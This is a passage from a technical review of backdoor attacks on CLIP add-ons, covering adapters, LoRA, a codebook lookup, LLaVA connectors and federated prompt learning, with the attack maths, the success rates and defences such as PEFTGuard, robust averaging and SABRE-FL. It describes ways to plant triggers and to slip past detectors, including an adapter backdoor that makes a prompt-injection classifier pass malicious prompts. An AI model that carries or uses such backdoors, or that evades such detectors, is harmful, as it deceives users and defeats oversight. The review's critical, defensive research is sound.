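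Fine-tuning with correct labels would be a fairer test, although earlier results with it are mixed. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, report that it can remove backdoors and preserve accuracy. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that the success rate of most attacks it tested stayed high after fine-tuning on clean images. Either result shows that clean accuracy and attack success can change independently in ordinary models. Liu and colleagues do not report how fine-tuning with correct labels affects VIPER.

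Their mathematical argument does not close the gap. It replaces the generator with a linear approximation and minimises a squared error with a penalty on large weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\lVert C\phi-Y\rVert^2+\mu\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

The matrix $C$ describes how the weights $\phi$ affect the outputs for clean and triggered images, and $Y$ holds the desired outputs. Liu and colleagues argue that the solution concentrates on directions in weight space that help with both kinds of image, if such directions exist. But a single direction can include a small change to every weight, so this concentration does not imply a small core. Liu and colleagues also assume that the two tasks overlap, which is close to what they are trying to prove.

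Another problem with Liu and colleagues' formula for the damage caused by pruning is that it gives only the increase in the total loss. They conclude that the loss must rise on both clean and triggered images, but the formula does not separate the two. If one weight served clean images and another served triggered ones, removing the second would raise the total loss without harming clean accuracy.

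Three experiments would test the fusion claim more directly. The first is to repeat the random-label epoch on a generator trained without a backdoor. If its accuracy also falls to a few percent, the original result is not evidence of fusion. The second is to fine-tune VIPER on triggered images with their correct labels and check whether this removes the backdoor while preserving clean accuracy. The third is to use random labels on clean images, as in *BaDExpert*. If clean accuracy collapsed while the trigger still worked, the two functions would be separable.

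## Backdoors in adapters and low-rank updates

Adapters and low-rank updates are the CLIP add-ons least tested for backdoors. A small module on top of CLIP's frozen features can probably carry a backdoor, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from other vision models, language models, a version of CLIP with an extra lookup step, and chat models that contain a CLIP encoder, rather than from attacks on CLIP-Adapter, Tip-Adapter or LoRA updates to CLIP.

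### What a trigger has to achieve

The formulas for these methods show what such an attack would require. The requirements below are deductions, not experimental results.

CLIP-Adapter receives nothing but the image feature $f(x)$. If a trigger left this feature unchanged, the adapter would give the same output with or without it, whatever its weights. The trigger must therefore move the feature, and it must move it to a place that clean images rarely reach. Otherwise the adapter will mistake some clean images for triggered ones. As with CoCoOp's context generator, a hidden unit in the adapter's first layer can tell the two apart if there is a direction $d$ and a threshold $b$ such that

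$$f(x)\cdot d<b<f(x+\delta)\cdot d$$

for nearly all images $x$. CLIP-Adapter's formula has no constant term to serve as the threshold, but the unit can get one from any component that all image features share.

When the unit outputs $h$, the second layer produces $h$ times a fixed vector $v$, which the adapter mixes into the feature. Leaving aside the adapter's other units, the target class $t$ overtakes the true class $y$ when

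$$\alpha h\,v\cdot(w_t-w_y)>(1-\alpha)\,f(x+\delta)\cdot(w_y-w_t)$$

The left side is the push towards the target, and the right side is the true class's lead in what remains of the original feature. This condition is easier to meet than the first because training can increase the length of $v$ as much as needed.

Unlike a backdoor in a fixed text prompt, such a backdoor could also work on classes absent from training. If the push is strong enough, the adapted feature points in almost the same direction as the target's text feature, so it is closer to that feature than to the text feature of any other class, old or new. The backdoor would still work only if the customer listed the target class and described it in similar words.

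Bai and colleagues' attack suggests that real triggers can meet the first condition. CoCoOp's context generator, which is similar in design to CLIP-Adapter, detected faint noise well enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%. CLIP-Adapter has about 15 times as many trained parameters as the whole CoCoOp add-on. Small patches may be harder to detect, as Jindal and colleagues found with CoCoOp.

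Tip-Adapter has no such threshold. The weight of each stored feature rises smoothly with its similarity to the new image, so a stored feature that matches triggered images will usually match similar clean images too. With $\beta=5$, a trigger that raises the similarity to one stored feature from 0.70 to 0.75 increases that feature's weight from 0.22 to 0.29, which is probably too little to separate triggered images from clean ones. Raising the similarity to 0.95 would increase the weight to 0.78, but the trigger would have to dominate the image's feature.

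Tip-Adapter-F gives an attacker more freedom because training can move the stored features away from those of any real image. The version without training is unusually easy to check, because a customer with the labelled images can run them through its own copy of CLIP and compare the results with the stored features.

LoRA avoids the first condition if it modifies the image encoder. It can then make the encoder more sensitive to a trigger that barely affects the frozen encoder's output, much as earlier attacks did by retraining the whole encoder. The main restriction is that the change to each weight matrix must have low rank. If LoRA modifies only the text encoder, the trigger can act only through the frozen image encoder, as with a fixed prompt.

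### Low-rank updates in another vision transformer

Liu and colleagues compared VIPER, their prompt-generating attack, with two add-ons of this general type. One was a rank-8 LoRA with 1.21 million trained parameters, and the other was Block Expansion, which inserts extra transformer blocks among the frozen ones and had 31 million. The table also gives the base model's accuracy, from a separate transfer test in the same paper.

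| Dataset | Base model accuracy | LoRA: clean accuracy / ASR | Block Expansion: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 86.16% | 89.30% / 100.00% | 90.20% / 98.58% |
| Caltech101 | 94.10% | 92.11% / 99.55% | 92.78% / 99.42% |
| OxfordPets | 96.87% | 91.68% / 100.00% | 93.75% / 98.94% |
| Food101 | 90.97% | 81.93% / 99.99% | 84.13% / 99.81% |
| DTD (textures) | 59.78% | 66.05% / 99.37% | 51.15% / 95.83% |
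| UCF101 (human actions) | 73.93% | 77.61% / 100.00% | 77.80% / 99.97% |
| Average | 83.6% | 83.1% / 99.8% | 81.6% / 98.8% |

The LoRA and Block Expansion add-ons both clearly carried the backdoor, but an attacker would struggle to present them as improvements. LoRA scored lower than the base model on three of the six datasets, including by 9 points on food. Block Expansion scored lower on four and also increased the processing time per image by more than a third. The comparison is rough, because the transfer test may have used a different classification layer.

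It is also unclear whether the backdoor caused these losses, because Liu and colleagues do not report results for a clean LoRA or a clean Block Expansion. They attribute the losses to the fixed weights, much as they blamed fixed tokens in visual prompts. But VIPER's generator also has fixed weights once trained, and a module with fixed weights can still respond differently to different images. LoRA adds $BAx$ to the output of a layer with input $x$, so its contribution changes with the image, and the nonlinear steps around it can treat clean and triggered images differently.

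Heavy pruning stopped the LoRA attack, but Liu and colleagues do not discuss its effect on clean accuracy, so the pruning may have destroyed the add-on itself. They report no pruning test for Block Expansion.

The high success rates would plausibly carry over to LoRA in CLIP's image encoder, because CLIP can use the same type of vision transformer. But this base model had a fixed classification layer and no text encoder, so the experiments cannot show whether the backdoor would survive when a CLIP user changes the list of classes.

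### A lookup table inside CLIP

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor in Seconds*, did attack CLIP, but they added a lookup step to the model instead of training an add-on. They call the stored entries a codebook. With a vision transformer, the altered model works as follows:

1. The model cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, as usual.
2. The codebook compares the vector at one position, by default the last patch, with the stored vector of the trigger.
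3. If the two are similar enough, the codebook replaces the vectors of the whole image with those of a stored picture from the target class, such as a cat.
4. The remaining layers process the stored picture and classify it as a cat.

The attacker needs no training and no access to CLIP's training data. A plain grey square as the trigger gave 100% ASR on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet for both the vision transformer and ResNet-50 versions of CLIP, without changing clean accuracy. A white square also reached 100%, but it lowered clean accuracy by up to two points because some ordinary photographs have a white patch in the same place. On ImageNet, the codebook could hold three triggers of different colours without lowering accuracy.

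The perfect success rates are unsurprising, because the comparison happens before the transformer mixes information between patches, when the trigger patch gives the same vector in every image. Tip-Adapter also looks up stored features, but only after the frozen encoder has blended the trigger with the rest of the image. The codebook's success is therefore weak evidence that Tip-Adapter could carry a backdoor.

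To make the altered model attractive, Guo and colleagues also stored some images of an unfamiliar kind and mapped them to ordinary ones. On a set of sketches, this raised the accuracy of a standard vision transformer from 41.65% to 50.29%. CLIP's accuracy rose only from 44.59% to 45.57%, which is a small incentive to download the altered version.

The attack does not change CLIP's trained weights, so comparing them with OpenAI's release would not reveal it. However, the victim has to run a model with an extra component, the codebook. A customer that loads its own copy of CLIP with standard code and accepts only adapter weights from a provider is not exposed. In this respect, the codebook is more like a hidden "if" statement in ordinary software than a backdoored adapter.

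### What language-model adapters suggest

Researchers have studied backdoored LoRA files most thoroughly in language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a single-author preprint, tests adapters that make Qwen 2.5, in its 1.5-billion-parameter version, label prompts as benign or as attempts to inject malicious instructions. The trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which refers to an internet standard, made the backdoored model label malicious prompts as benign.

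Adding 10 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones had no effect, but 15 gave an average ASR of 31%, 20 gave 73%, and 25 (about 4% of the total) gave 100%. Clean accuracy stayed at roughly 95% to 97%. A larger Qwen model was easier to attack: ASR reached 58% with five poisoned examples and nearly its maximum by 15.

The rank of the update also mattered. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters had an average ASR of 53%, while those of rank 16 and 32 reached 100%. Clean accuracy was almost the same at all three ranks, so a low rank may limit the backdoor before it limits the legitimate task. However, Liu and colleagues' rank-8 LoRA reached an ASR of almost 100% in a vision transformer, so the limiting rank evidently depends on the model, the trigger and the training.

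The backdoor responded to more than its original trigger. With 50 poisoned examples, references to other RFC documents activated it 96% of the time, compared with 17% for similar references to other standards. The adapter seems to have learned to recognise "RFC" rather than the general form of a technical citation. An adapter for a Llama model, trained with the same trigger, learned to respond to the word "per" instead, so the attacker's choice of trigger does not fully determine what will activate the backdoor.

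Something similar may happen in CLIP, where Jindal and colleagues activated a prompt backdoor with reconstructed noise patterns. But words and noise differ too much for us to predict from the language results which other image patterns would activate the backdoor.

It may also be possible to recognise a malicious adapter without running it. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, collected 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier to distinguish them by their weights. For LoRA, the method multiplies each pair of thin matrices, which gives updates of the same size whatever their rank, then stacks the updates from all layers and passes them to a small neural network. Across 11 combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 98.33% to 100%.

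Sun and colleagues also tried the method on a vision transformer adapted to CIFAR-10, with a white 5 × 5 square in the corner as the trigger. Detection accuracy was 99.67%. This is their closest experiment to CLIP, but again the model had no text encoder.

These figures apply when the detector has been trained on the same kind of attack it is tested on. When Sun and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on another, accuracy was usually between 50% and 64%, where chance is 50%. Training on three attacks, with a method designed to improve generalisation, raised accuracy on a fourth to between 90% and 95%. A detector trained on LoRA did no better than chance on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Adapters with weight matrices of a different size require a new detector.

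Sun and colleagues also simulated attackers who could train their own copy of the detector and adjust an adapter's weights to fool it. They conclude that evasion damages the adapter substantially, but in one of their tests, a moderate adjustment let about 65% of backdoored adapters escape detection, while their average ASR was still 79% and clean accuracy remained at 97%.

Repairing an untrusted adapter may be harder than detecting one. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the situation of a CLIP user with a verified base model, where the base is trusted and frozen and only the adapter is suspect. The method compares how the base and adapted models internally distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then adjusts the adapted model's internal signals as it runs. Across three language models, it reduced average ASR from 74–78% to 39–50%, while fine-tuning and pruning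 hardly reduced it. Accuracy on the legitimate task, mathematics problems, fell by one to two points. CLIP classifiers do not refuse requests, so this comparison has no obvious counterpart for them.

The language results are most relevant to LoRA in CLIP's image encoder, where the update can also affect the layers that process the trigger. They are less relevant to CLIP-Adapter and Tip-Adapter, which receive only the encoder's final output. The poisoning rate may not carry over either. In a ten-class task with 16 images per class, 4% of the training set is only six images, far fewer than the 25 examples that produced the 100% result. PEFTGuard's trained detector also does not apply directly to CLIP-Adapter, because it examines updates to a transformer's attention layers, whereas CLIP-Adapter consists of two separate matrices outside the encoder.

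### Chat models with a trained connector

Some chat models that accept images combine a CLIP image encoder with a language model. A small module between them, the connector, converts image features into vectors that the language model can process. Developers often freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector, so it works much like an add-on for CLIP.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5's connector, a small two-layer network. They restricted the attacker to this module because anyone could detect changes to the encoder or the language model by comparing them with the public weights. The attacker trained the connector on 3,000 examples so that the trigger would make the model output "you have been hacked lol". Across six attacks, the attack success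 rate was between 82% and 100% for image captions and between 92% and 100% for questions about images.

This is probably the best evidence that a small network can recognise triggers in frozen CLIP features and act on them, but the connector has two advantages over CLIP-Adapter. It receives separate features for each patch of an image, so a small trigger can remain visible in one of them, while CLIP-Adapter receives a single feature for the whole image. The connector's output also goes to a large language model, which can turn a small change in its input into a completely different answer, while CLIP's scoring rule only compares the adapted feature with the class descriptions.

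Yang, Zhou and colleagues compared malicious connectors with clean ones to locate the backdoor. Training changes a connector's weights mainly along a few directions. Most of these directions were within 30 degrees of each other in the two kinds of connector, but one direction in the malicious connectors differed by more than 70 degrees. Removing that direction reduced the attack success rate to zero. Keeping only that direction did not preserve a strong backdoor, so the attack also relied on changes that served the legitimate task.

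The malicious and useful functions therefore overlapped, but at least in this small network, the defender could still remove the malicious function and keep the useful one. After a repair using 64 clean examples, ASR was zero for all six attacks, and caption quality improved for five of them and fell slightly for the sixth. Liu and colleagues claim that removing VIPER's backdoor forces the defender to give up the module's usefulness.

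Yang, Zhou and colleagues also report a test on ImageNet with CLIP itself, in which their repair reduced ASR from 95.29% to zero without lowering accuracy. They do not specify in the main text which weights the attacker had trained. If these included the image encoder, the result applies to an altered base model rather than a malicious add-on.

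## Backdoors in federated prompt learning

The attacks described so far assume that a single party trains the add-on. Federated prompt learning divides the training among many participants, so an attacker controls only part of it. But the attacker can reach every participant just by joining the training, because they all receive the shared prompt.

### How participants train a shared prompt

Federated learning trains a model on data that never leave their owners. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *PromptFL*, applied it to CLIP. Each participant, or client, holds a copy of the frozen base model and some labelled images. Training repeats four steps:

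1. A central server sends the current prompt to the clients.
2. Each client trains that prompt on its own images.
3. Each client sends its new prompt to the server and keeps its images.
4. The server averages the prompts, and the next round begins.

PromptFL uses a fixed prompt like CoOp's. With 16 context vectors, a client sends 8,192 numbers per round, or about 33 kilobytes. In the PromptFL paper, Guo and colleagues use average mobile connection speeds to estimate that a phone could download CLIP once in 1.4 minutes, whereas exchanging a full model of 100 million parameters over 100 rounds would take 9 hours. They leave the prompts out of the calculation because these are so small. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026), an overview, mistakenly presents these estimates as the result of performance evaluations.

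The method also stays accurate when clients have very different images. On Caltech101, the shared prompt reached 94.12% accuracy in the most uneven setting, while federated training of the whole model reached 29.89%. With evenly distributed images, the two were within two points of each other.

### What averaging does to a malicious update

If all $N$ clients have equal weight, the server computes

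$$P^{r+1}=P^{r}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(P_i^{r}-P^{r}\big)$$

where $P^r$ is the shared prompt in round $r$ and $P_i^r$ is client $i$'s version after local training. One malicious client among 20 therefore contributes only 5% of its intended change.

The effect can build up over many rounds, however. Let $s_r$ be the strength of the backdoor in the shared prompt, where 1 is the strength the attacker reaches in its own copy. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the clients is malicious and honest training removes a fraction $k$ of the backdoor in each round. Then

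$$s_{r+1}=\rho+(1-\rho)(1-k)\,s_r$$

With one malicious client in 20, the strength after the first round is 0.05. If honest training leaves the backdoor alone ($k=0$), the strength rises to 0.64 after 20 rounds and 0.99 after 100. If honest training removes 10% per round, it levels off at

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)k}$$

which is 0.34 for one client in 20 and 0.77 if a quarter of the clients are malicious.

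A better trigger can make up for a weak backdoor. In the earlier example of a fixed prompt, the trigger raised the target's relative score by 0.04, enough to overcome a margin of 0.03. If averaging leaves only 34% of the difference between the text features, the gain falls to 0.014 and the attack fails. The attack would work again if the trigger shifted the image features by 0.23 instead of 0.1. The server averages the prompts but not the trigger, so the attacker can keep retraining the trigger against the latest shared prompt.

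This calculation is approximate because text features do not change in exact proportion to the prompt. An attacker could multiply its update by 20 to cancel the averaging, but such a large update would be easy to spot, and none of the three published attacks below does this.

### Three attacks

In all three attacks, the attacker controls the malicious clients' images, labels and prompt updates, but cannot change CLIP's encoders, the honest clients or the server's averaging rule. The table gives averages over datasets for the vision transformer version of CLIP, with the range of attack success rates (ASRs) in brackets.

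| Attack | Clients | Malicious share | Datasets | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SABRE-FL*, June 2025 | apparently 8 | 25% | 5 | 72.1% | 41.5% (16.3–93.9%) |
| BadPromptFL (Zhang and colleagues), August 2025 | 20 | 10–40% tested | 8 | 76.2% | 88.0% (68.2–99.5%) |
| ShadowFPT (Zhai and colleagues), 2026 | 20 | 5% | 3 | 71.5% | 96.4% (90.4–100.0%) |

The clean accuracies are not comparable because the datasets differ. The ShadowFPT figures are for text prompts and are averages over nine rules for combining the clients' updates, most of them designed to resist attacks.

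In SABRE-FL, each malicious client trains its own faint noise trigger, modelled on the one in Bai et al.'s BadCLIP. The attack hardly affected clean accuracy, which averaged 72.7% without it. But it worked reliably only on aircraft, where the attack success rate was 93.9%. The next highest rate was 41.7% on flowers, and on pets it was 16.3%. Aircraft may be the easiest case because CLIP can barely tell aircraft models apart, so the trigger has only small margins to overcome.

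*SABRE-FL* attributes the lower success rates to dilution by honest clients, and two of its other tests support this. ASR exceeded 80% on most datasets when at least half of the clients were malicious. Training the trigger for five passes over the data instead of one raised ASR from 31.6% to 58.4% on Caltech101 and from 3.0% to 22.6% on food, as one would expect if a better trigger compensates for a diluted prompt. However, the longer training made no difference on pets, where halving the noise gave a higher ASR than doubling it (27.3% against 6.0%). Chance therefore probably affects some of these figures considerably.

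It is also unclear which kind of prompt the team attacked. The paper's formulas describe a fixed prompt, but its diagram includes a context generator, which would give the trigger a second way to affect the text features.

In BadPromptFL, the malicious clients cooperate on one trigger. In each training step, they adjust the trigger with the prompt held fixed, then the prompt with the trigger held fixed. Each client had six images per class, and training lasted 100 rounds. The attack success rate was already high after 10 to 20 rounds, so the attacker would not need to stay for all 100. It approached 100% in most tests when more than 20% of clients were malicious.

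Several things may explain why this attack did better than the one in SABRE-FL. Its common trigger pulls the shared prompt in one direction, whereas separate triggers may pull it in different directions. BadPromptFL also trained for longer and used stronger noise. Its reported signal-to-noise ratio of about 35 decibels corresponds to a typical change of 4.5 per colour value, while SABRE-FL allowed at most 4.

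The abstract's claim of success rates above 90% holds for five of the eight datasets. Clean accuracy on Caltech101 fell from 95.58% to 95.13%, and on human actions from 79.30% to 77.61%. For some other datasets, the loss of clean accuracy is hard to establish because the paper reports inconsistent figures. With ResNet-50 as the image encoder, clean accuracy on flowers under attack is 61.1% in the text but 91.84% in the results for the same attack without a defence.

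The ShadowFPT attack needs only one malicious client among 20. Each client has five classes that no other client has, and the malicious client is assumed to have images of the target class. The honest clients therefore never train the prompt on images of that class, which may make the attack easier.

Zhai and colleagues emphasise that ShadowFPT raised the attack success rate on Caltech101 from 19.81% to 90.36%. The lower figure is the strongest rival attack's average over all nine server aggregation rules, many of which stopped it almost completely. With plain averaging, the rival reached 64.58% and ShadowFPT reached 92.41%.

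They also compare ShadowFPT's clean accuracy with that of rival attacks, not an unattacked prompt. On the flowers dataset, ShadowFPT's text prompt averaged 60.85%. Zhang and colleagues report 71.3% for plain CLIP there, so participants might have been better off without the shared prompt. The rival attacks also scored below 71.3%, which suggests that the low accuracy was partly due to the training set-up.

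### Shadow triggers

ShadowFPT starts before the federated training does. The attacker takes the public CLIP model and trains a 32 × 32 pixel patch, the "shadow trigger", for the bottom right corner of the image. The training images come either from the malicious client or from 100 ImageNet classes. Writing $x^\delta$ for an image with the patch, the attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos(f(x^\delta),z_t)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{l\in K}\big(1-\cos(h_l(x^\delta),\mu_l)\big)\Big]$$

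The first term moves the image feature towards $z_t$, the target's text feature from ordinary hand-written prompts. At each layer $l$ in a set $K$ of image encoder layers, the second term moves the internal features $h_l$ of triggered images towards $\mu_l$, the average for real images of the target class.

Once federated training begins, the malicious client first retrains the patch against the current shared prompt. It then trains its own prompt on clean and triggered images and uploads only the prompt. Because the patch produces much of the backdoor effect, the prompt needs little change. When Zhai and colleagues plotted the clients' prompts in two dimensions, the malicious prompt lay almost at the centre of the honest ones, while other attacks produced clear outliers.

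It is therefore unclear how much of the backdoor is in the prompt. On Caltech101, the average attack success rate was 21.32% for a random patch, 49.75% for the shadow trigger without the later attack steps, and 90.36% for the full attack. The shadow trigger thus misleads the model about half the time without a malicious prompt, as an ordinary adversarial perturbation would.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the remaining 40 points to "backdoor injection". But they describe this stage as including both retraining the patch and training the malicious prompt, so removing it may have removed both. They did not test an attacker that retrains its patch every round but uploads a benign prompt. If ASR stayed near 90% in that test, the shared prompt would contain hardly any backdoor.

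ShadowFPT also worked on visual prompts, with an average ASR of 97.63%. It averaged 98.95% on prompts with learned vectors in both encoders, as in MaPLe, so neither type of prompt protects against this kind of trigger.

### Robust averaging

Instead of taking a plain average, a server can combine the updates in a way that limits the influence of unusual ones. These are some common rules:

- **Trimmed mean** sorts the clients' values for each number in the prompt, discards the highest and lowest few, and averages the rest.
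- **Median** takes the middle value for each number.
- **Norm bounding** shrinks any update that exceeds a size limit.
- **Krum** selects the update closest to the majority.
- **FLAME** groups similar updates, excludes those it judges malicious, limits the size of the rest and adds noise.

All of these defenses rely on malicious updates looking different from honest ones, which is a weak assumption when clients train on different classes. If honest updates to one parameter range from −0.5 to 0.5, a malicious change of 0.3 would not stand out. Krum can even help the attacker, because it is likely to select a malicious prompt that lies in the middle of the honest ones.

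In Zhang and colleagues' tests of BadPromptFL on five datasets, a version of Krum left the average ASR at 92%, about the same as with plain averaging. Adding noise to the updates, a technique from differential privacy, lowered it to 64%. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar, lowered it to 35%. But these two defences reduced clean accuracy from 82% to 60% and 57% respectively, below the 64% that CLIP achieved without any training. A defence that combines several measures of unusual updates preserved accuracy and reduced ASR to 29%, but with ResNet-50 as the image encoder, it left ASR at 89%.

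ShadowFPT resisted all nine aggregation rules it was tested against, including Krum, trimmed mean and FLAME. Averaged over datasets and kinds of prompt, ASR was between 96.63% and 98.30%. The lowest rate for any single combination was 83.76%. These results fit the claim that the malicious prompts look normal, but they would be similar if the retrained patch caused nearly all of the attack's success, because no aggregation rule can remove a patch.

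### How SABRE-FL looks for malicious clients

SABRE-FL's defence examines the clients' image features as well as their prompts. It relies on triggers shifting those features in a recognisable way, and it works as follows:

1. Before training, the server adds noise triggers to some images from Caltech101 and runs clean and triggered images through CLIP's image encoder.
2. It trains a small two-layer network, the detector, to tell the two kinds of feature apart.
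3. In each round, every client sends the features of its training images along with its prompt.
4. The server runs the detector on these features and calculates a score for each client.
5. It excludes the $m$ clients with the highest scores and averages the other prompts.

The score of client $k$ is the share of its $n_k$ image features that the detector $D$ flags:

$$S_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}D(z_j^k)$$

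The detector can be trained without data from the clients' tasks. It was more than 90% accurate on features of single images from five datasets not used in its training, and a client's score combines the results for many images. If the detector is right 90% of the time, it flags about 10% of an honest client's images and 26% of the images of a client that has put triggers on a fifth of them. A client with triggers on only one image in 20 would score 14%, which is much harder to tell from an honest score.

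The table compares the defence with four averaging rules against SABRE-FL's own attack.

| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | ASR on aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 41.5% | 93.9% |
| Norm bounding | 72.0% | 37.1% | 86.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 71.3% | 27.7% | 83.1% |
| Median | 71.9% | 25.7% | 79.4% |
| FLAME | 71.4% | 8.0% | 16.4% |
| SABRE-FL | 71.7% | 4.4% | 7.6% |

SABRE-FL did best on every dataset, but FLAME was not far behind and does not require clients to reveal their image features. SABRE-FL's detector also had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of trigger it had to find. Its success did not depend much on using Caltech101 as training data, since a detector trained on flowers also kept ASR low.

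The defence was less reliable in harder settings. With 32 clients, ASR on aircraft was 24.7%. When the classes were spread most unevenly over the clients, the defence failed on aircraft, where ASR was 89.6% with it and 81.3% without it. On food, in the same setting, it only reduced ASR from 56.7% to 37.3%. A client with just a few classes has an unusual set of features even if it is honest, which may cause detection errors. This is a serious weakness because uneven data is common in federated learning.

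The server also has to know roughly how many clients are malicious. Setting $m$ slightly too high did little harm in the tests, but each missed attacker weakened the defence. On textures, ASR was 11.3% with one malicious client left in and 25.5% with four. For both datasets where the paper reports the two sets of results, those with two missed clients are identical to those of the 32-client test, so the detector may have missed two attackers there as well.

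A more basic problem is that the server relies on features that the clients supply. The attacker controls the malicious clients' devices, so it could train on triggered images and send the server only the features of clean ones, and the scoring rule would not detect this. To prevent it, the server would need proof that the features came from the images used in training.

Collecting these features also makes federated prompt learning less appealing. Guo and colleagues argue that PromptFL protects privacy partly because the prompts do not directly contain visual features, but SABRE-FL collects those features. The SABRE-FL team considers the risk small because the frozen encoder was not trained to preserve the details of individual images, but acknowledges that data reconstruction methods are improving. The features for 100 images come to 51,200 numbers, 25 times as many as in the four-vector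 prompts used in SABRE-FL's experiments.

Zhai and colleagues cite SABRE-FL as one of the defences whose assumptions their attack undermines, but it is not among the nine they tested. SABRE-FL may detect the attack more easily than the averaging rules do, because the attack moves image features a long way and SABRE-FL checks those features directly. However, the attack could still evade it, because the features move towards those of real images of the target class and the detector was trained to recognise noise rather than patches.

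Zhang and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, on BadPromptFL using 500 images. It flagged none of the four models tested, and a real server would not normally have access to that many client images.

### How realistic the setting is

Some of the assumptions are mild. Every client needs the base model to train the prompt, so the attacker has full access to it. A server that receives only prompts cannot check the images used to train them, and good accuracy on clean images does not reveal a backdoor.

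The share of malicious clients is harder to justify. If the clients are phones, an attacker would need to control thousands of them to reach 25%. With one malicious client in 1,000, the backdoor in the earlier calculation levels off at a strength of about 0.01. One malicious participant in 20 is more plausible in a small group of companies or hospitals, but the members would usually know each other and have contracts, so an attacker would have more to lose.

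BadPromptFL and ShadowFPT also assume that every client takes part in every round. In the standard procedure that Guo and colleagues describe, the server selects a small sample of clients for each round, so a lone attacker would miss most rounds and honest training would have longer to weaken the backdoor. As with the other backdoors, the attacker also has to get the trigger into other participants' images after training. ShadowFPT's trigger is a visible patch that covers about 2% of the image.

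No deployed system is known to train CLIP prompts this way. *SABRE-FL* mentions Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit scoring at WeBank as uses of federated learning, but these systems predict words, recognise speech and assess loans. Guo and colleagues' figures for phones are estimates of feasibility. The three attack papers simulate their clients with public image collections, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not test any real-world system.

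## Telling a backdoor from an adversarial perturbation

A high attack success rate (ASR) does not prove that an add-on contains a backdoor. In most of these attacks, the attacker optimises the trigger with full access to CLIP's frozen encoders, so the trigger may mislead any copy of CLIP, whatever add-on it uses. ShadowFPT's patch, for example, worked about half the time before the attacker had trained any malicious prompt.

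### Two causes of the same behaviour

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes an unaltered model misclassify it. *ATAC* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP, defines it as any $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$ for which CLIP misclassifies $x+\delta$. The attacker usually finds it in many small steps that each increase the model's error, and has to repeat the search for every image.

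A universal adversarial perturbation is a single $\delta$ that works on many different images. It can also have a target. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, search for one by solving

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(t)\big)\big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<\epsilon$$

where $g(t)$ is the text feature of a description that the attacker picks. If $t$ is "a photo of a cat", a successful $\delta$ makes CLIP classify all kinds of photographs as cats. Someone who saw only the model's answers could not tell this from a backdoor, because clean images still get the right class and altered ones get the attacker's.

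A search for a universal perturbation changes only $\delta$, while backdoor training changes $\delta$ and the add-on together. Backdoor training therefore includes a search for a universal perturbation, and some or all of the attack's success may come from the trigger alone.

The first phase of Bai et al.'s BadCLIP, which optimizes only the trigger, is a search for an adversarial perturbation, because the untrained context generator cannot yet contain a backdoor. The learning rate is 0.1 in this phase and 0.002 afterwards, so much of the final trigger pattern may come from the first phase. Bai et al. report neither the attack success rate at the end of this phase nor the effect of the finished trigger on clean CLIP.

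### The two-by-two test

To tell a backdoor from an adversarial perturbation, a tester can run clean and triggered images through the model, first with a clean add-on and then with a malicious one, and measure how often the model predicts the target class in each of the four combinations.

| | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean add-on | $R_{00}$: the baseline | $R_{01}$: the effect of the trigger alone |
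| Malicious add-on | $R_{10}$: the effect of the add-on alone | $R_{11}$: the usual ASR |

With a pure backdoor, only $R_{11}$ is high. If $R_{01}$ is high as well, the trigger is a universal perturbation and the attack hardly needs the add-on. A high $R_{10}$ means that the add-on simply favours the target class, which would also ruin clean accuracy. For cases in between, a rough measure of how much the trigger achieves by itself is

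$$s=\frac{R_{01}-R_{00}}{R_{11}-R_{00}}$$

which is 0 for a pure backdoor and 1 for a pure universal perturbation.

Hand-written prompts are the easiest clean add-on to compare against, but they may be too lenient a test for an attack on image-conditioned prompts. A benign context generator also turns image features into context vectors, so a trigger could mislead the model through that generator and still be harmless with a hand-written prompt. The fairest comparison is an add-on of the same type, trained on the same images without an attack.

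The tester should also record how many triggered images the clean model classifies correctly, because $R_{01}$ counts only images assigned to the target. A trigger that made clean CLIP confuse dogs with horses would leave $R_{01}$ at the baseline if the target were "airplane".

### The result for Bai et al.'s BadCLIP

Xiang and colleagues ran this test in 2026 as part of DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), an audit of five reproduced CLIP backdoors. They used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP with OpenAI's weights and tested on CIFAR-10, where one image in ten belongs to the target class.

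| What the test keeps | Images assigned to the target |
|---|---|
| Malicious prompt and trigger | 100.00% |
| Malicious prompt only | 10.02% |
| Trigger only | 9.98% |
| Neither | 10.19% |

The three low rates differ by about 20 images in 10,000, so $s$ is effectively zero. The trigger by itself did not move images towards the target, so the attack in this reproduction was a backdoor.

Bai and colleagues' comparison of clean and triggered features could not establish this, because all four combinations used the malicious context generator.

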